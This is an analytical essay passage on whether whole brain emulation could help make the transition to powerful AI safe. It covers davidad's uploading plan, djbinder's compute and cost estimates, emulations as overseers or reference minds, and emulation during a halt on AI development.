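- The change to a world with machine intelligence might be slower, which would leave more time to keep control. But the reasons for expecting this are unclear.

Bostrom also expected a second transition, from emulations to more powerful AI. Emulations could make that transition safer, since they would be closer to the AI in speed and ability than we are. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but couldn't say whether it would reduce the total risk of both.

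The idea became more urgent as forecast dates for human-level AI moved closer. In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford to ask whether emulation could arrive in time. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for the strategy to work: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to greatly speed up emulation, and that effort must not create other serious risks.

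David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan that he thought might, with unlimited funding, produce human emulations before 2040. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion organised by jacobjacob, explains the plan's appeal. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might not finish their work before powerful AI arrives, and emulation would let them think faster.

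The plan was expensive even before anyone ran an emulation. Davidad wanted to expand the brain's tissue 11-fold in each direction and label dozens of kinds of membrane protein. According to a calculation in the discussion, the expanded brain would fill 1.9 cubic metres and take 600,000 microscopes ten years to image. At $200,000 each, the microscopes would cost about $120 billion. X-ray beamlines might do the imaging for $3 billion, but X-rays can distinguish few labels, so this would work only if researchers could infer a synapse's proteins from its shape.

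### The competitiveness cost

If emulations do less work than AI on the same chips, companies and countries that follow an emulation-first plan will fall behind those that ignore it. Jacob Cannell called this the economic parity challenge at the workshop. According to Foresight Institute's summary of his talk, the total cost of emulation, including both scanning and running, must be no higher than that of the AI it would replace.

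Suppose a careful group runs only emulations, its rivals run only AI, and AI does R times as much work per chip. To match its rivals' output, the group needs R/(R + 1) of all the chips, which is two thirds if R is 2 and 99.6% if R is 250.

djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most complete estimate of the cost. One emulation would need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, mainly for their memory, and renting them would cost $40,000 an hour. The full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips and $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The table gives djbinder's comparisons and a recalculation of each.

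| Compared with | djbinder's inputs | djbinder's result | Recalculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the same person | $200 an hour; emulation runs at 1 to 5 times real time | 40 to 200 times the cost | 20 to 400, using the full range of rents |
| AI instances on the same chips | 8 to 16 chips each | 1,250 to 2,500 instances | 250 to 2,500 times the work |
| Larger future AI models | 100 chips each | About 200 instances | 40 to 200 times the work |
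| An AI model writing a 2,000-word memo | 3,000 tokens at $10 to $30 per million | About a million times the cost | 270,000 to 4 million, if a person needs three hours |

These ratios depend on several assumptions:

- An H100 rents for $2 an hour, and the scan and the research behind the emulation are free.
- The builders can delete many weak synapses without harm. If they can't, each emulation needs about 40,000 chips.
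- The emulation works as well as the original person and never rests.
- In the recalculated ratios for AI instances, one instance does as much in an hour as a person does.

The last assumption overrates AI for some jobs, since current models still fail at much ordinary office work. But djbinder's count of instances is probably too low, because one copy of a model's weights can serve many users at once. At the speeds and model sizes assumed earlier for the world's chip supply, 20,000 H100s could in principle generate text for 440,000 users.

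A commenter on davidad's plan reached a similar hardware figure by a much rougher method, though the agreement is probably mostly luck. The commenter guessed that an emulation would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4, then admitted that this was ten times too high. The corrected multiple is 30,000. At the commenter's figure of four A100 chips per copy of GPT-4, an emulation would need 120,000 A100s, or about 38,000 H100s.

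### Five times real time, at best

Davidad's plan depends on speed as much as on price. In djbinder's model, the program updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any starts the next. At five times real time, a step can last only 20 microseconds. Each of the 20,000 chips holds 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic for them takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves about nine for passing spikes between chips. At ten times real time, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is less than the arithmetic takes.

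The limit of five times real time may be optimistic. The arithmetic takes 11 microseconds only if the chips run at their peak 16-bit speed and each exponential in the neuron equations takes very few FLOP. If an exponential takes 20 FLOP, the arithmetic takes about 30 microseconds and the limit falls to 3.3 times real time.

Memory traffic may be a tighter limit. With the earlier allowance of 64 bytes for each spike that arrives at a synapse, 20,000 H100s could run an emulation at only 0.6 to 1.9 times real time. Deleting weak synapses and storing numbers in 16 bits might raise this to 1.5 to 5 times real time. An hour of an emulated person's work is therefore likely to cost well over $8,000, the low end of djbinder's range.

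More chips would let an emulation run faster, at least until the delay in sending messages between chips takes up the whole time step. But chips are scarce. djbinder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If 1% of them went to emulations, 20 emulations could run at the end of 2026 and 50 a year later.

Twenty emulations running at five times real time would do the work of 100 people working around the clock. That would be a big addition to a small research field, but it would cost $7 billion a year, while hiring people for the same number of hours would cost $175 million. The extra money would bring results sooner, because hiring more people doesn't make any one of them think faster.

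Opinions differ on whether the shorter wait would be enough. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one person expected that a community of unenhanced researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years. At five times real time, that would take 20 years. Another guessed that the community would settle on a plausible solution that didn't work, and that everyone would die.

### Overseers and reference minds

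The extra compute may matter less if a safety plan needs only a few emulations. They could check the work of AI systems, which would do nearly everything else. Foresight Institute reports that workshop participants thought emulations could help oversee AI and supply human feedback for its training.

The AI industry could afford to run ten emulations. Running one continuously for a year would cost $350 million, so ten would cost $3.5 billion, or about a third of a percent of what the industry spends on equipment and buildings each year.

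However, ten emulations can't read much. An emulated person who reads 250 words a minute at normal speed would read about 28 tokens a second when run at five times real time. The 1,250 AI instances that could run on the same chips would write 62,500 tokens a second at 50 tokens each. An overseer reading at that speed could read less than one word in 2,000. Other AI systems would have to choose what the overseer saw, and somebody would have to trust those systems.

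Ordinary people could read the same samples for at most a fortieth of the price, and nobody would have to die for a brain scan. Emulations do have one advantage as overseers. Their builders could save an emulation's state, ask it the same question in several forms and compare the answers. This would be a good test for bias or bribery, but it isn't obviously worth $350 million a year.

A related proposal is to keep an emulation that AI developers could study or consult as a reference for human values. A century of reflection by one emulated person would be affordable, at $7 billion if run at five times real time. But it would again take too long, because the run would last 20 years and djbinder expects the important decisions about AI to come much sooner. One person may also be a poor sample of humanity, so the builders might need many scans. Language models have already learned a lot about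 human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people. These are good reasons to doubt that a reference emulation is necessary, though a model that can describe human values doesn't necessarily act on them.

Both proposals assume that the emulated person is trustworthy, and djbinder doubts this too. Developers can see more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and have tested them far more. The difference in testing is the stronger reason for doubt, because the builders of an emulation could record every spike. They would still have to interpret the recordings, which nobody can do for a human brain. An emulated person would also be in a very strange situation, perhaps with great power and no body, and good character in ordinary life is limited evidence of how anyone would behave there.

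Volunteers might not be typical either, since the scan would kill them. A sceptic in the discussion of davidad's plan expected fanatics to come forward. Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers and people who are already dying. A dying volunteer seems the least worrying, but a safety plan needs people with particular skills, and few will be willing at the right time.

### Cheaper, less detailed emulations

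Another reply is that the overhead will shrink. Builders might leave out detail or distil the emulation into a smaller network. One team at the workshop proposed starting with a mouse, using a method that wouldn't require understanding every part of a neuron. According to Foresight Institute, the $10 million project would record everything the mouse saw and heard during its life, use machine learning to infer a network that behaves like the mouse, and then scan its brain to check the result.

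An emulation would cost no more than the person it copies only if it fit on 100 H100s at normal speed, or 500 at five times real time. Five hundred H100s have 40 terabytes of memory, which is less than two bits for each of the brain's 1.7×10^14 synapses. A real synapse seems to store at least 4.7 bits, and the program also has to store which neurons each synapse connects. An emulation on current chips would therefore have to drop or merge most of the synapses to compete with human wages, and shrink much further to compete with AI.

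An emulation can lose a lot of detail and still do useful work, but it may lose the values and judgement that made the person worth copying. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that "a distorted human-ish mind" would probably come before any faithful emulation. Such a mind might be good enough for a buyer who wants cheap labour, but not for a safety plan, which depends on the copy having the original's values.

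Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, says scientists also haven't agreed on how accurate a copy must be to be "good enough". djbinder thinks it quite possible that an emulation would be "effectively drunk or insane", given how easily drugs alter people's thinking. Such errors might take weeks to show.

Long-term learning is the easiest detail to leave out of an emulation. In the comments on his plan, davidad wrote that any method he knew of would probably produce emulations unable to learn or form memories. Participants disagreed about whether this would matter. One imagined emulating a mathematics olympiad medallist on the way into the exam, and guessed that the emulation would still do well. Another replied that the medallist had done the important learning in the months before, and that a mind that can only apply what it already knows is much like GPT-4.

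The second view now looks more accurate, since AI models prove theorems far beyond olympiad level. Davidad suggested that emulations without memory might still be useful if they could split hard problems into small pieces and pass them around, but he was very unsure this would work. He also wrote that he was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he didn't think it would save the world even if the emulations could learn.

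### Emulation during a halt on AI

The overhead matters much less if governments stop everyone from building more powerful AI. A careful group would then have no rivals to fall behind, so it could take its time and use as much compute as an emulation needs. djbinder considers this the best scenario for emulation, and the only one in which people might gradually enhance an emulation until it was smarter than any human. djbinder would still worry about the result, because making a person much smarter would change them more than any drug does.

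The halt has to last long enough. djbinder estimates how long emulation would take if very capable AI were available to help with the science:

- Finding the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, depending on how many batches of neurons researchers have to grow.
- Emulating a mouse and checking its behaviour would take another 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a human brain would also take 2 to 4 months.

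The project might take six months if everything worked the first time, but djbinder thinks more than a year is realistic. If a halt is equally likely to collapse in any month and lasts a year on average, it has a 37% chance of lasting through a 12-month project and a 14% chance of lasting through a 24-month one.

These times assume that the halt comes after AI has become extremely capable, and that the emulation project is allowed to use it. A halt meant to prevent such AI would have to come earlier, so the project would have to do its research without it. Schons estimated that without that help, the first human emulation would come in the late 2040s, or possibly decades later. The halt would then have to last more than 20 years.

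Inspectors would also have to tell whether the chips were running emulations or training AI models. The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could, at 40% of their rated speed, train a 10^26 FLOP model in about five months.

djbinder uses the halt scenario to ask whether it is worth paying for emulation research now, and gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all. If they would be, there is another 10% chance that world politics allows a halt. A $100 million investment would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, which raises the chance of finishing before the halt collapses by perhaps 0.3 percentage points. If finishing in time cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, then:

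0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3×10^-6

That is a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million. Every number in the calculation is a guess, and someone who thought a halt was likely could easily get a result ten times higher. But the result barely depends on how much compute an emulation needs, and it is small mainly because early funding saves so little time.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

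A separate objection to emulation-first plans is that they could bring dangerous AI closer. Before an emulation project is finished, AI developers could use its findings to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Bostrom thought this was a likely result of an incomplete emulation project and considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind.

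Daniel Eth hoped better tools could reduce the danger. His *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argued that nanoscale probes, which would record from neurons inside the brain, could favour true emulation over neuromorphic AI.

Opponents of emulation research doubt that any tool would help enough. They argue that a group working toward copying a whole brain will be able to copy a piece of cortex first. If the group uses machine learning to fill gaps in its data, the result becomes more capable but no more human. A project this large would probably leak even if the group tried to keep it secret. These opponents conclude that emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and that it is much more likely to stop partway.

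Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees about projects that aim at a complete human emulation but disagrees about connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that small studies have already collected most of the relevant data because the cortex seems to learn in much the same way throughout. Social instincts such as compassion depend on thousands of distinct groups of neurons deeper in the brain. A map of the whole brain would show researchers which groups to study, and what they learned might help them design AI that cares about people. Byrnes accepts that such a map could speed up AI a little but thinks the benefit outweighs that risk.

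Byrnes's critics reply that safety researchers have made such trades before, with bad results, and that a whole-brain map includes the cortex. He is right that different kinds of neuroscience carry different risks, but his case depends on nobody learning much about the cortex from the new map, which is hard to predict.

djbinder tried to put a number on the effect and found that $100 million of emulation research would bring powerful AI forward by about a day. The estimate assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI's progress and that the money adds about 7% to a year's relevant neuroscience. This is reassuring about small grants. It is much less reassuring about a project on the scale of davidad's, especially one that discovered the brain's learning rules, because past averages say little about a breakthrough of that kind.

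### How much overhead each plan could bear

The plans differ greatly in how much compute they can use. The table measures overhead as the number of chips for one emulation divided by the 16 chips that djbinder allows for a large AI instance, so an emulation on 20,000 chips has an overhead of 1,250. The world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is the supply sold through 2025. The shares of it in the last three rows are illustrative.

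| Plan | Most chips per emulation | Overhead it could bear |
|---|---|---|
| Compete with AI for ordinary work | 16 to 80 | 1 to 5 |
| Compete with human wages | 100 to 500 | 6 to 31 |
| One overseer, on 1% of a data centre with 1.5 million chips | 15,000 | 940 |
| 100 fast researchers, on 10% of the world's chips | 20,200 | 1,300 |
| Five reference minds, on 1% of the world's chips | 40,400 | 2,500 |
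| 100 emulations during a halt, on half of the world's chips | 101,000 | 6,300 |

In the first two rows, the higher figures are for emulations running at five times real time. On these numbers, open competition is far from feasible, the overseer plan falls slightly short, the research plan barely fits, and the last two plans have some room to spare.

That room would disappear if a faithful emulation needed thousands of compartments per neuron. Emulating one person would then take 10^21 FLOP/s, and the arithmetic alone would require nearly 8 million H100s, or half of the world's chips.
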